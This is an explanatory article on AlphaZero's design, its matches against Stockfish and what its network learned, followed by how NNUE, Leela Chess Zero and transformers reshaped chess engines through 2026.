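In chess, 12 grids mark where each side's six kinds of piece stand, and two more record whether the position has occurred before. The input includes these 14 grids for each of the last eight positions, for a total of 112. Another seven grids give the color to move, the move number, the four castling rights and the number of moves without progress, which is included because 50 such moves make a draw.

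The network assigns a probability to each chess move, encoded as one of 64 squares to move a piece from and one of 73 ways to move it. The 73 ways comprise 56 straight or diagonal moves (eight directions and up to seven squares), eight knight moves, and nine pawn promotions to something other than a queen. Most of the 4,672 combinations are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. DeepMind also tried a plain list of moves for chess and shogi. Training was slightly slower but the result was almost identical, so AlphaZero's strength did not depend on this encoding.

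DeepMind used a lower noise setting for games that typically have more legal moves. A lower setting concentrates the noise on a few moves. In Go, the chess setting would have spread the noise over some 250 moves, and hardly any of them would have gained enough probability for the search to try them.

Finally, very long games of chess and shogi counted as draws. AlphaZero received no other game knowledge, such as piece values, opening moves or endgame tables. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights.

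### Four hours on 5,000 chips

For chess, shogi and Go alike, 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated the self-play games. The 2017 paper reports that 64 second-generation TPUs trained the networks. The final version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), reports 16, and a much longer training run for Go.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
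|---|---|---|---|
| Program to overtake | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Lee |
| Time to overtake it (2017) | 4 hours | under 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Time to overtake it (2018) | 4 hours | 2 hours | 30 hours |
| Full training (2017) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Full training (2018) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |

Stockfish won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, and Elmo was the 2017 computer shogi champion. The times at which AlphaZero overtook each program come from games played at one second per move.

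AlphaZero's first four hours of self-play used so much hardware that a single TPU would have needed more than two years to do the same amount. Over the full nine hours, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, about 1,360 every second.

In Go, the fully trained AlphaZero won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. AlphaZero evidently didn't need the extra training examples that AlphaGo Zero got by rotating and reflecting board positions. But AlphaGo Zero was stronger after 40 days of training, and DeepMind did not report a match between that version and AlphaZero.

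### The 2017 match against Stockfish

AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 (25 of them with White) and drawing 72. Its score of 64 out of 100 corresponds to a gap of about 100 Elo points. In shogi it beat Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws.

Critics soon objected to the conditions of the chess match. Each program had exactly one minute per move, but Stockfish is designed to budget its time across the whole game and spend more of it on difficult moves, as Deep Blue did. DeepMind also used Stockfish 8, which was already a year old.

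Stockfish had only 1 GB of memory for its table of positions already searched, which saves it from searching them again when a different order of moves leads to them. It searched 70 million positions per second, or about 4.2 billion in a minute. With a quarter of a byte for each, the table could hold only a small fraction of them.

Stockfish also played without an opening book. DeepMind published ten of the games, all wins for AlphaZero. In three of them, Stockfish accepted the same pawn sacrifice and reached the same position after White's eleventh move. With a book, it would probably have avoided that position.

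These handicaps could explain much of a gap as small as 100 points, but they explain less convincingly why Stockfish did not win a single game.

### The 2018 matches

The 2018 paper reported new matches that answered most of the objections:

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish version | Stockfish 8 | 2016 champion in the main match, the version of January 13, 2018 in an extra one |
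| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB table | 44 processor cores, 32 GB table |
| Openings | No book | No book in the main match, a strong book or set openings in extra ones |

In the main match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. Its score of 57.5% corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points, half the earlier figure. Longer thinking time may explain some of the drop, because better play produces more draws. But AlphaZero won so many more games than it lost that it was clearly the stronger program under these conditions.

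The extra matches tested whether the result depended on the opening. AlphaZero beat Stockfish from each of the most popular human openings, and also from the positions used in the 2016 championship. Many of those positions favour one side, so both programs lost more games. AlphaZero also beat the January 2018 version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. Against the book, AlphaZero varied its opening moves slightly to avoid repeating games, and lost some extra games as a result.

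AlphaZero still won the match when DeepMind gave it a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. In shogi, it won 46% of games against Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's time, compared with 91% at full time.

After this, the objections about time, memory and the opening book no longer applied. The objection about the Stockfish version still applied, but less strongly, because the newest version DeepMind tested was eleven months old when the paper appeared.

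The two programs' hardware is harder to compare, because AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, which Stockfish could not have used, and there is no agreed way to equate the power of the two kinds of processor. DeepMind's 2018 announcement, *AlphaZero*, describes a first-generation TPU as roughly as fast as a Titan V, a graphics processor anyone could buy. The match at one tenth of the time also suggests that AlphaZero had much more computing power than it needed.

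However, nobody outside DeepMind could repeat the matches, because the company did not release the program. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes sharing its code and networks as "technically infeasible". Independent researchers had only the published games and descriptions, as with Deep Blue.

### How 80,000 positions per second beat 70 million

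In the 2017 match, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million. ChessBase (2017), a chess news site, wrote that if AlphaZero's understanding made up for searching so many fewer positions, it was "a major paradigm shift".

Part of the explanation is that AlphaZero's policy directs the search to a few promising moves, much as Shannon proposed for his type B programs. Its value network can also capture combinations of features that a weighted sum misses. But the search averages the values of the positions it visits, and averaging had made earlier Monte Carlo programs weak at chess.

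Suppose you leave your queen undefended and your opponent has 30 replies. One takes the queen, for a value of −0.9 to you, and the other 29 leave the game level at 0. If the search visits all replies equally, the average is −0.03 and the blunder looks harmless. If the policy and the early results send 90% of the visits to the capture, the average is −0.81. With a good policy, averaging gives nearly the same answer as minimax.

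Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging also suits a neural network's errors. If five moves are all worth 0 and the network rates them at 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, the average is 0, which is correct. Minimax takes the highest rating, 0.3, so it passes the largest error up the tree. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by putting the same network into an alpha-beta search. It can't be a general rule either, since Stockfish later combined alpha-beta search with a small neural network.

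Counting positions also ignores how much computation goes into each one. In a longer 2021 version of their study, McGrath and colleagues describe AlphaZero's network as 20 blocks, each with two layers of 256 filters. Every filter multiplies 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 numbers by weights at each of the 64 squares. Forty such layers need

40 × 256 × 64 × 2,304 ≈ 1.5 billion

multiplications for a single position. At 80,000 positions per second, that makes 120 trillion multiplications per second.

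Stockfish's 64 threads each handled about 1.1 million positions per second. On a processor running at two to three billion cycles per second, that leaves 2,000 to 3,000 cycles for each position. A cycle can include more than one operation, so the comparison is rough, but AlphaZero did perhaps several hundred times as much arithmetic per second as Stockfish while searching almost 900 times fewer positions. The difference in speed shows that AlphaZero searched far more selectively, but not that it needed less computation.

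### Giving up a bishop for a pawn

The ninth of the ten published games from 2017 contains a typical AlphaZero sacrifice. After 29 moves the two sides were level in material by Shannon's count. Each had a queen, a rook and six pawns, and AlphaZero, playing White, had a bishop and a knight against Stockfish's two bishops. Stockfish's king was stuck in the centre.

AlphaZero's bishop then took a pawn on g6 that another pawn defended (30.Bxg6). If Stockfish had recaptured immediately, AlphaZero's queen could have taken the pawn on e6 with check, protected by the knight on g5. So Stockfish first took the knight, then took the bishop after AlphaZero's queen recaptured (30...Bxg5 31.Qxg5 fxg6). AlphaZero had gained one pawn for a bishop and was two points down.

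AlphaZero played 32.f5, pushing a pawn to a square where two black pawns could take it. Stockfish did not take it, and two moves later the pawn reached f6, where another white pawn protected it. Black's pawns on d5, e6 and g6 obstructed its remaining bishop, which could move only on light squares. The players exchanged queens on move 39, with White still a bishop down. White's king then advanced to e7, where it could help the f-pawn promote, and Stockfish resigned after move 52.

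Losing the bishop lowered the material count immediately, but the benefit took about 20 moves to appear. AlphaZero's evaluation had to reflect the value of the trapped pieces long before its search could reach a win.

The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games for a book. In DeepMind's announcement, Sadler says that AlphaZero's pieces "swarm around the opponent's king", and DeepMind adds that the program seems to value material less than players usually do. ChessBase tested the engine Houdini on another of the published sacrifices, 21.Bg5 in the fifth game, and Houdini did not find the move in an hour on a laptop.

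### What the network knows about chess

AlphaZero learned without human games, so its network might have represented chess in a way unrelated to human ideas. McGrath and colleagues tested this with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network, trained to predict something the network was not trained to output, such as whether the side to move can capture the enemy queen. If such a simple formula predicts this well for new positions, the information must be present in the network in an accessible form.

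"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" used positions from 100,000 human games, labelled with the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation function and 116 custom concepts. It trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer of AlphaZero's network and at many stages of the network's training. For comparison, it also trained probes on the raw board input and on a network with random weights.

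Probes could predict many human chess concepts from the activations of a trained network. A probe on the tenth layer could account for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's total score. Another could predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network looks ahead a little before any search begins. Probes predicted other concepts, many of them about pawns, poorly or not at all.

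The concepts also appeared in a recognisable order over a million training steps:

- The network learned most of what it knows about material between steps 10,000 and 30,000.
- King safety, threats and mobility became important to its evaluation from about step 32,000.
- It adopted standard openings between steps 25,000 and 60,000 and refined them for the rest of training.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, examined games between versions from different stages of training without having seen these results. He thought the version from step 16,000 evaluated material crudely and the one from step 32,000 evaluated it soundly. The later version won all 100 games between the two. He attributed the next improvement mainly to king safety.

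McGrath and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the network's evaluation of a position from piece counts alone. The formula gives each type of piece a single average value, which hides any variation between positions. After 128,000 training steps, these values were close to the usual ones, so AlphaZero's sacrifices fit better with a bishop's value depending heavily on the position than with a low rating of bishops in general.

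AlphaZero's openings developed differently from human ones. In the earliest recorded games, nearly everyone started by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players tried more alternatives over the centuries. AlphaZero began with all 20 first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Its preferences also varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, experts consider Black's two main replies on the third move equally good. Of four training runs, two ended with a strong preference for one reply and two for the other.

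A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with the concept. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) addressed part of this problem in Hex, where an AlphaZero-style program gave similar results. It added behavioural tests, which linked the concepts in the network to its moves.

### Teaching its ideas to grandmasters

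Probes can find only concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new concepts and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's activations that separated the two, which they treated as a candidate concept.

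The researchers next tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero. They took a version that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on the others. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns found in human games could account for them as well as patterns found in AlphaZero's own games could.

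The grandmasters solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which provoked Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The weakness on h6 made it possible to sacrifice the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept had solved none of the first four puzzles but solved two of the next four.

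Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Each player had only about a dozen puzzles at each stage, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They also acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for more surprising moves.

A control group could have tested that. When the researchers taught the early version of AlphaZero, they compared the concept puzzles with random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the four grandmasters as Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already worked on AlphaZero with several of the researchers, so at least one player was familiar with its style.

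### Three kinds of generality

DeepMind's announcement calls AlphaZero "a single system" that mastered three games. Whether that is true depends on which kind of generality it refers to.

One kind of generality is the ability of a single algorithm to learn many games. AlphaZero demonstrated this for chess, shogi and Go, with the rules, encoding and noise setting supplied separately for each. Alpha-beta search is also general in a sense, since both Stockfish and Elmo use it, but people had to design an evaluation function for each game. Programs that could play any game from its rules already existed, though Silver and colleagues describe them as comparatively weak. AlphaZero was the first to combine this breadth with play above the level of the best specialised programs in chess and shogi. DeepMind suggests that it could master any game of perfect information, which goes well beyond the three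 it tested.

A second kind is one trained system that can play many games, which AlphaZero did not achieve. Its chess network takes 8 × 8 grids as input, so it cannot process a Go position, and it has no output for dropping a captured piece in shogi. The shogi and Go networks started from random weights, so they did not benefit from the chess training.

The third is transfer, which means applying what a system has learned to a task it was not trained for. A strong human player could still play reasonable chess if pawns could no longer advance two squares on their first move. Neither AlphaZero paper reports how a trained network would cope with a change like that. In its announcement, DeepMind concedes that AI systems often fail on "even slightly modified tasks" and presents AlphaZero as a step towards solving the problem. But for each new game, DeepMind trained a new network from scratch,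 using the exact rules and thousands of chips.

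## How Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero brought neural networks into chess engines

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so anyone who wanted to test its method on chess had to rebuild it. In January 2018, a month after the first AlphaZero paper, Gary Linscott, one of Stockfish's developers, announced Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project to do so. Stockfish adopted a tiny neural network in 2020 but kept its alpha-beta search. Stockfish has won every season of the main engine championship since then.

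### AlphaZero rebuilt by volunteers

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) grew out of Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how Leela's training and search follow AlphaZero's.

DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's training games, while Leela relies on volunteers. They download the latest network, let it play itself on their own computers and send the games to a central server for training. By June 2025 they had produced more than 2.5 billion games, over fifty times as many as AlphaZero played.

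Leela entered the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in April 2018, in the lowest division. It lost 25 of 28 games, and its only win came when the opposing program crashed. Ten months later it reached the Superfinal, where it lost to Stockfish by one point in 100 games. It beat Stockfish 53.5 to 46.5 in the next Superfinal, in May 2019. That win was better evidence for AlphaZero's method than DeepMind's own matches, because outsiders had rebuilt the program and Stockfish's developers had no reason to complain about the conditions.

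But the handcrafted Stockfish remained competitive with Leela. Stockfish 11, the last version with a purely handcrafted evaluation function, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero, according to its release notes. AlphaZero had led by about 100 Elo points in its first match and 50 in its second. Stockfish 11 might still have lost to AlphaZero, since an engine's gains against its own earlier versions tend to shrink against other opponents. Leela won the Superfinal again in April 2020, and Stockfish took the title back that July, still without a neural network.

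### A network cheap enough for alpha-beta

AlphaZero's network needs about 1.5 billion multiplications to score one position. An alpha-beta engine on an ordinary processor has to score tens of millions of positions a second, so it can't use a network that requires anywhere near that much computation.

Yu Nasu solved the problem for shogi in 2018 with NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network" with the initials reversed. Another Japanese programmer, Hisayori Noda, added NNUE to an experimental version of Stockfish in early 2020.

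The network's inputs are simple statements about the position that are either true (1) or false (0). Each combines the square of a king with the square of one other piece, for example "the white king is on e1 and a white knight is on g1". With 64 king squares, ten kinds of other piece (five for each side) and 64 squares for that piece, there are

64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960

inputs for each king. No more than 30 of them can be 1 at once, because a chess game never has more than 30 pieces besides the kings. Including the king's square lets the network learn, for instance, that a pawn on g2 matters more when the king is sheltering behind it.

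Each input has a column of weights, with one weight for each unit in the first layer. Since the inputs are always 0 or 1, the engine can add up the columns for the inputs that are 1, without multiplying.

After a move, most of that sum is still correct. When White plays the knight from g1 to f3, one input changes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the engine subtracts one column and adds another. With three units and made-up weights, the update looks like this:

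| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums before the move | 12 | −5 | 30 |
| Column to subtract (knight on g1) | 4 | −2 | 7 |
| Column to add (knight on f3) | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Sums after the move | 14 | −2 | 26 |

Stockfish's first network had 256 such units for each king. Adding up 30 columns from scratch takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions, but the update takes only 512 operations. A capture changes three columns, because it also removes a piece. A king move changes every input that includes that king's square, so the engine has to redo the whole sum for that king.

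All this works only because the engine keeps the sums from before the nonlinear function. It must recompute the later layers in full, but they are small. They take the 512 numbers from both kings to 32 units, then to another 32, then to a single score:

512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440

multiplications, about 86,000 times fewer than AlphaZero's network needs.

The weights are also whole numbers, with 16 bits each in the first layer and 8 bits in the others. A processor can add twice as many 16-bit integers in one instruction as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Integer addition is exact, so rounding errors can't build up over thousands of updates.

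### What the network added to Stockfish

Stockfish's developers merged NNUE into the program on August 6, 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that in the 60,000 fast test games that justified the merge, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of 93 Elo points over the version without it. With twice the thinking time and eight processor threads, the gain was 89 points.

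Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the network roughly halved Stockfish's search speed, to over 50 million positions per second. But Stockfish evaluated positions so much more accurately that it became stronger overall.

This is a much cleaner test of what learning adds to chess than AlphaZero's matches were. AlphaZero differed from Stockfish in evaluation, search and hardware. The two versions here shared a search algorithm and a processor, so the difference between them came from the evaluation function.

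The developers trained the network to predict the scores that moderate-depth searches had given to millions of positions. The first of those scores had to come from searches that used the handcrafted evaluation, so the network began by imitating human-written rules combined with search. It could still surpass the rules alone, for the same reason that AlphaGo Zero's network could learn from its own search.

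Stockfish 12, the first release with NNUE, came out in September 2020. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put the total gain over Stockfish 11 at about 130 points. In matches between the two, Stockfish's release notes say, version 12 typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost. (A game pair is two games from the same opening, with the engines swapping colors.)

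Stockfish still used its handcrafted evaluation when one side was far ahead in material, because speed mattered more than accuracy in those positions. *Stockfish NNUE* attributes a gain of about 20 Elo points to using both evaluations.

The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who had studied AlphaZero's games, tried the new version of Stockfish in matches of his own. He wrote in *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal* that he was most surprised to find it defended even better than the old Stockfish. He did not consider defence a particular strength of self-learning engines.

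### Stockfish learns from Leela

For Stockfish 14, in 2021, the developers combined billions of positions scored by Stockfish with billions scored by Leela. According to Stockfish's release notes, the free use of both sets was "essential for the progress made". Leela's share of the data then grew. According to the notes for later versions, Stockfish 18 was trained on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, and for Stockfish 19 a strong Leela network rescored all of the training positions, which by then numbered hundreds of billions.

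The two approaches are no longer really separate. Stockfish's small, fast network learns to reproduce the position evaluations of Leela's large, slow one, which learns through self-play. Stockfish's training is supervised, but most of what its network learns derives from the method that AlphaZero introduced.

In July 2023 Stockfish's developers deleted the handcrafted evaluation. They had kept it as a possible source of ideas for new network inputs or search improvements, but it hadn't produced any. The code made up about a quarter of the program, and removing it weakened the engine by roughly 2 Elo points in tests of 100,000 games each, according to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*. Stockfish 16.1 was the first official release without it.

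People still choose the network's inputs, which number in the tens of thousands. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) calls them "human-picked features". Stockfish 18 added inputs for threatened pieces, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. These resemble the features that Deep Blue's team designed, except that nobody decides how much a threat or a pair of pawns is worth.

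| | Stockfish 11 (2020) | Stockfish 19 (2026) | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Features, search rules | Network inputs, search rules | Input format, search rules |
| Learned | Some weights, by automatic tuning | Evaluation | Evaluation and policy |
| Search | Alpha-beta | Alpha-beta | Monte Carlo tree search |

### Leela's transformers

Leela began with a convolutional network like AlphaZero's, a design that suits chess less well than Go. A 3 × 3 filter carries information only one square further in each layer, so information about a bishop on a1 takes seven layers to reach h8.

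Leela Chess Zero's *2022 Progress!* (2023) recounts that in 2022 a contributor known as Arcturai built a policy output based on attention, the mechanism behind large language models. In an attention layer, each square computes how relevant every other square is to it and takes in information from them in proportion. Information about a bishop elsewhere on the board can therefore reach h8 in one step. The project later replaced its whole network with a transformer, which is built mainly from attention layers.

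*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting design, which treats the 64 squares as separate inputs, much as a language model treats words. When the network calculates how relevant one square is to another, it adds a learned, position-dependent adjustment for the geometry of the board. In one example, with a white rook on c1 and a pinned black knight on c5, the ordinary attention scores favour important pieces and the adjustment favours squares a rook's move away. Together they pick out the knight.

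The best of Leela's transformers has 191 million weights. Monroe and colleagues tested it in the full Leela engine against a convolutional network with 195 million weights, also in the full engine. The transformer was over 100 Elo points stronger at all three time limits they tried. For comparison, they note that 14 months of work on Stockfish, from version 16 to version 17, added about 46 points.

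Using transformers, Leela won three smaller TCEC events ahead of Stockfish (a knockout cup in 2023 and two Swiss tournaments in 2024), but it never won back the main title.

### The championships, and the position in late 2026

Stockfish and Leela have met in 13 Superfinals:

| Season | Ended | Stockfish's evaluation | Stockfish–Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | February 2019 | Handcrafted | 50.5–49.5 |
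| 15 | May 2019 | Handcrafted | 46.5–53.5 |
| 17 | April 2020 | Handcrafted | 47.5–52.5 |
| 18 | July 2020 | Handcrafted | 53.5–46.5 |
| 19 | October 2020 | Mostly NNUE | 54.5–45.5 |
| 20 | February 2021 | Mostly NNUE | 53–47 |
| 21 | August 2021 | Mostly NNUE | 56–44 |
| 23 | November 2022 | Mostly NNUE | 58.5–41.5 |
| 24 | April 2023 | Mostly NNUE | 52–48 |
| 25 | October 2023 | NNUE only | 52–48 |
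| 26 | June 2024 | NNUE only | 57–43 |
| 27 | January 2025 | NNUE only | 58.5–41.5 |
| 28 | September 2025 | NNUE only | 57.5–42.5 |

The closer results of 2023 are consistent with Leela's adoption of transformers. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) credits them with closing "much of the performance gap with Stockfish", but the gap soon widened again.

Leela didn't reach the final of TCEC season 29, which ran from January to April 2026. It came third in the top division with 31 points, behind Stockfish (35) and the newcomer Reckless (34), according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. Like Stockfish, Reckless combines alpha-beta search with an NNUE network. Its author, Arseniy Surkov, first applied to enter TCEC in August 2024. Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41 in the final to win its 19th title, the 12th in a row, according to Chessdom's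 *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

Stockfish 19 was released in September 2026. Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18, which had gained up to 46 over Stockfish 17. On the most powerful hardware, Stockfish 18 could search over 500 million positions per second, about four times Deep Blue's average.

The best-known public ratings come from CCRL, a group of volunteers who run engines against one another. On its list for games at 15 minutes per 40 moves, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Stockfish was still at about 3650 in November. A 208-point gap corresponds to an expected score of 77% for Stockfish, far more than it ever managed against Leela in a Superfinal. Leela's rating depends heavily on the graphics processor it runs on,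 and the championship uses a powerful one.

The top engines are now very close in strength. In July 2026, on its list for a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, CCRL rated Stockfish 18 at 3827 and an earlier version of Reckless at 3821, each with a margin of error of 3 points.

### Why the old search survived

Chess programmers eventually adopted only the learned evaluation from AlphaZero, although in 2018 its whole design had looked likely to replace the traditional engine. There are good reasons for this choice, but championship results don't establish how much each one matters.

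In chess, overlooking a single reply can lose the game, and alpha-beta search is good at finding such replies. If a queen is about to be captured, Stockfish's search will usually reach the capture, so its network only has to evaluate the positions at the end of the lines. A small network can do this easier job well. AlphaZero and Leela use a learned policy to choose which moves to explore, and when the policy is wrong, they may find the crucial reply too late.

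NNUE also removed the old objection that neural networks were too slow for chess. It exploits a feature particular to board games, that one move changes very little of the board. It runs on the processor of any laptop or phone, while Leela needs a graphics processor to play at its best.

Stockfish also benefited from its training data, which let its small network copy the judgements of a large one. A small network trained by self-play alone might not have become nearly as good. Stockfish needed the large network only during training, whereas Leela runs its large network every time it evaluates a position.

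Some of Stockfish's lead may come from how heavily it is tested. Monroe and colleagues point out that its developers test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year, on thousands of processor cores. If Leela's search had received the same attention, the scores might be closer.

Large networks also still see some things that a fast search misses. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, give an example from a game in which Leela, playing Black, had a lost position but built a fortress, a setup that the stronger side can't break through. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still put itself the equivalent of seven pawns ahead. Its score stayed above three pawns, which normally means a near-certain win, for over 100 moves. A Leela-style transformer that looked at the same position once, without any search, gave a 76% chance of a draw and put 93% of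 its policy on the only move that held. Search doesn't help much here, because every line just ends in another position that the evaluation function gets wrong. (Stockfish 18's release notes say that it evaluates fortresses significantly better.)

### Chess with little or no search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested how well a neural network could play chess without any search. They took 10 million human games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, which produced 15 billion examples. The scoring would have taken about 24 years on one processor. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these scores. To play, it predicts a score for each legal move and picks the move with the highest one.

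In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level, but say that copying Stockfish's search perfectly is not yet possible.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that the same network rated only 2299 in a tournament against other programs. Ratings on Lichess also run well above those from over-the-board chess, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games, where people make fewer mistakes. The network also depends on positions that resemble its training data. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, its play drops close to amateur level, according to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025).

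Monroe and colleagues tested Leela's networks in the same kind of tournament. A network can play the move its policy ranks highest, which takes one evaluation, or evaluate the position after every legal move and choose the best, which is a one-ply search.

| Network | Method | Rating | Puzzles solved | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela transformer | Policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
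| Leela transformer | Every legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Leela convolutional | Policy | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Leela convolutional | Every legal move | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |
| Ruoss and colleagues | Every legal move | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |

Monroe and Chalmers, using a scale with the same anchor, list AlphaZero's network at 1620 when it plays the policy's top move and 1853 when it evaluates every legal move. The Leela transformer's policy is about 750 points stronger than AlphaZero's. The transformer also beats DeepMind's network that plays without search, using less than a fiftieth of the computation, so most of the progress came from a design that fits the chessboard and from better training data.

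These networks are "searchless" only when they play. The Leela transformer trained on games in which an earlier network had searched 600 positions for each move. Monroe and colleagues found that using a transformer or a convolutional network as that earlier network made almost no difference, which suggests that the quality of the search's choices mattered most. The trained network may even do something like search itself. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in 2024 that one of Leela's transformers represents the best future moves internally, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on them.

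If so, this internal lookahead doesn't go very deep. Miłosz and colleagues tested the Leela transformer on positions with a forced checkmate, counting a position as solved only if every move was right:

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without search | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

A checkmate in five is nine plies deep, which is routine for an alpha-beta engine.

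Miłosz and colleagues then tried to improve the network, which had already learned from a strong search, with rewards from self-play games. They used no search during this training or in play. After 2,000 training steps, their best version solved about 81% of the checkmates in four but gained only about 17 Elo points. Even that gain probably overstates the method's benefit, because this version was the best of many configurations.

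A version trained on puzzles alone solved 96.8% of a large set, up from 93.9%, but its rating fell by 258 points. High puzzle scores are therefore poor evidence that a network plays well. *CHSM8* (October 2026) still describes searchless transformers as making tactical errors that an engine that searches would not.

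## A modern chess engine on a 1995 computer

Stockfish's rating is now about 1,000 points above Deep Blue's, but it also runs on much faster computers. To see how much of the progress came from better programs, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini ran modern chess software on a desktop PC with an Intel processor released in 1995. He published the results in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov in 1996?* (2026).

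The computer has a 200 MHz Pentium Pro processor and 64 MB of memory. It would have cost four or five thousand dollars new, while IBM spent several million on Deep Blue. The computer starts from a floppy disk and runs a tiny custom operating system that does little except connect the chess engine to the internet. Carlini had language models write nearly all the code.

### Old and new software on old and new hardware

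One of the two engines Carlini worked with was Crafty, a leading free program of the 1990s. He ran its 1996 version on the Pentium Pro and on a modern PC with a Ryzen 7 processor. He then added modern methods to the old program, including better search rules and an NNUE network like Stockfish's.

The other engine was Stockfish. For the basic port, Carlini made only the changes needed to run it, such as fitting it into 64 MB. For the tuned version, he also adjusted the algorithm to suit the old processor.

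| Program | Computer | 1 second per move | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, 1996 version | Pentium Pro | 1999 ± 90 | 2383 ± 77 | – |
| Crafty, 1996 version | Ryzen 7 | 2614 ± 97 | – | – |
| Crafty with modern methods | Pentium Pro | 2718 ± 34 | 2974 ± 74 | – |
| Stockfish, basic port | Pentium Pro | 2496 ± 64 | 2940 ± 76 | – |
| Stockfish, tuned | Pentium Pro | 2846 ± 35 | 3109 ± 79 | 3180 ± 80 |

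He also played a 100-game match between a modern engine on the Pentium Pro and the 1996 Crafty on modern hardware. The modern engine won 78 games, drew 17 and lost 5, a score that corresponds to a gap of about 320 Elo points. At one second per move, tuned Stockfish on the old PC is 232 points above old Crafty on the new one, while the modernised Crafty on the old PC is only 104 points above it. The match result therefore fits Stockfish better.

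Carlini extrapolated his headline rating of 3300 at classical speed from faster games. A classical game allows about six minutes per move, counting the time spent thinking on the opponent's turn, and one old PC can't play enough games that slowly to measure a rating. He had measured 3180 at 30 seconds per move and assumed that each tripling of the time adds 70 points, which gives about 3350. He then subtracted 50 for diminishing returns.

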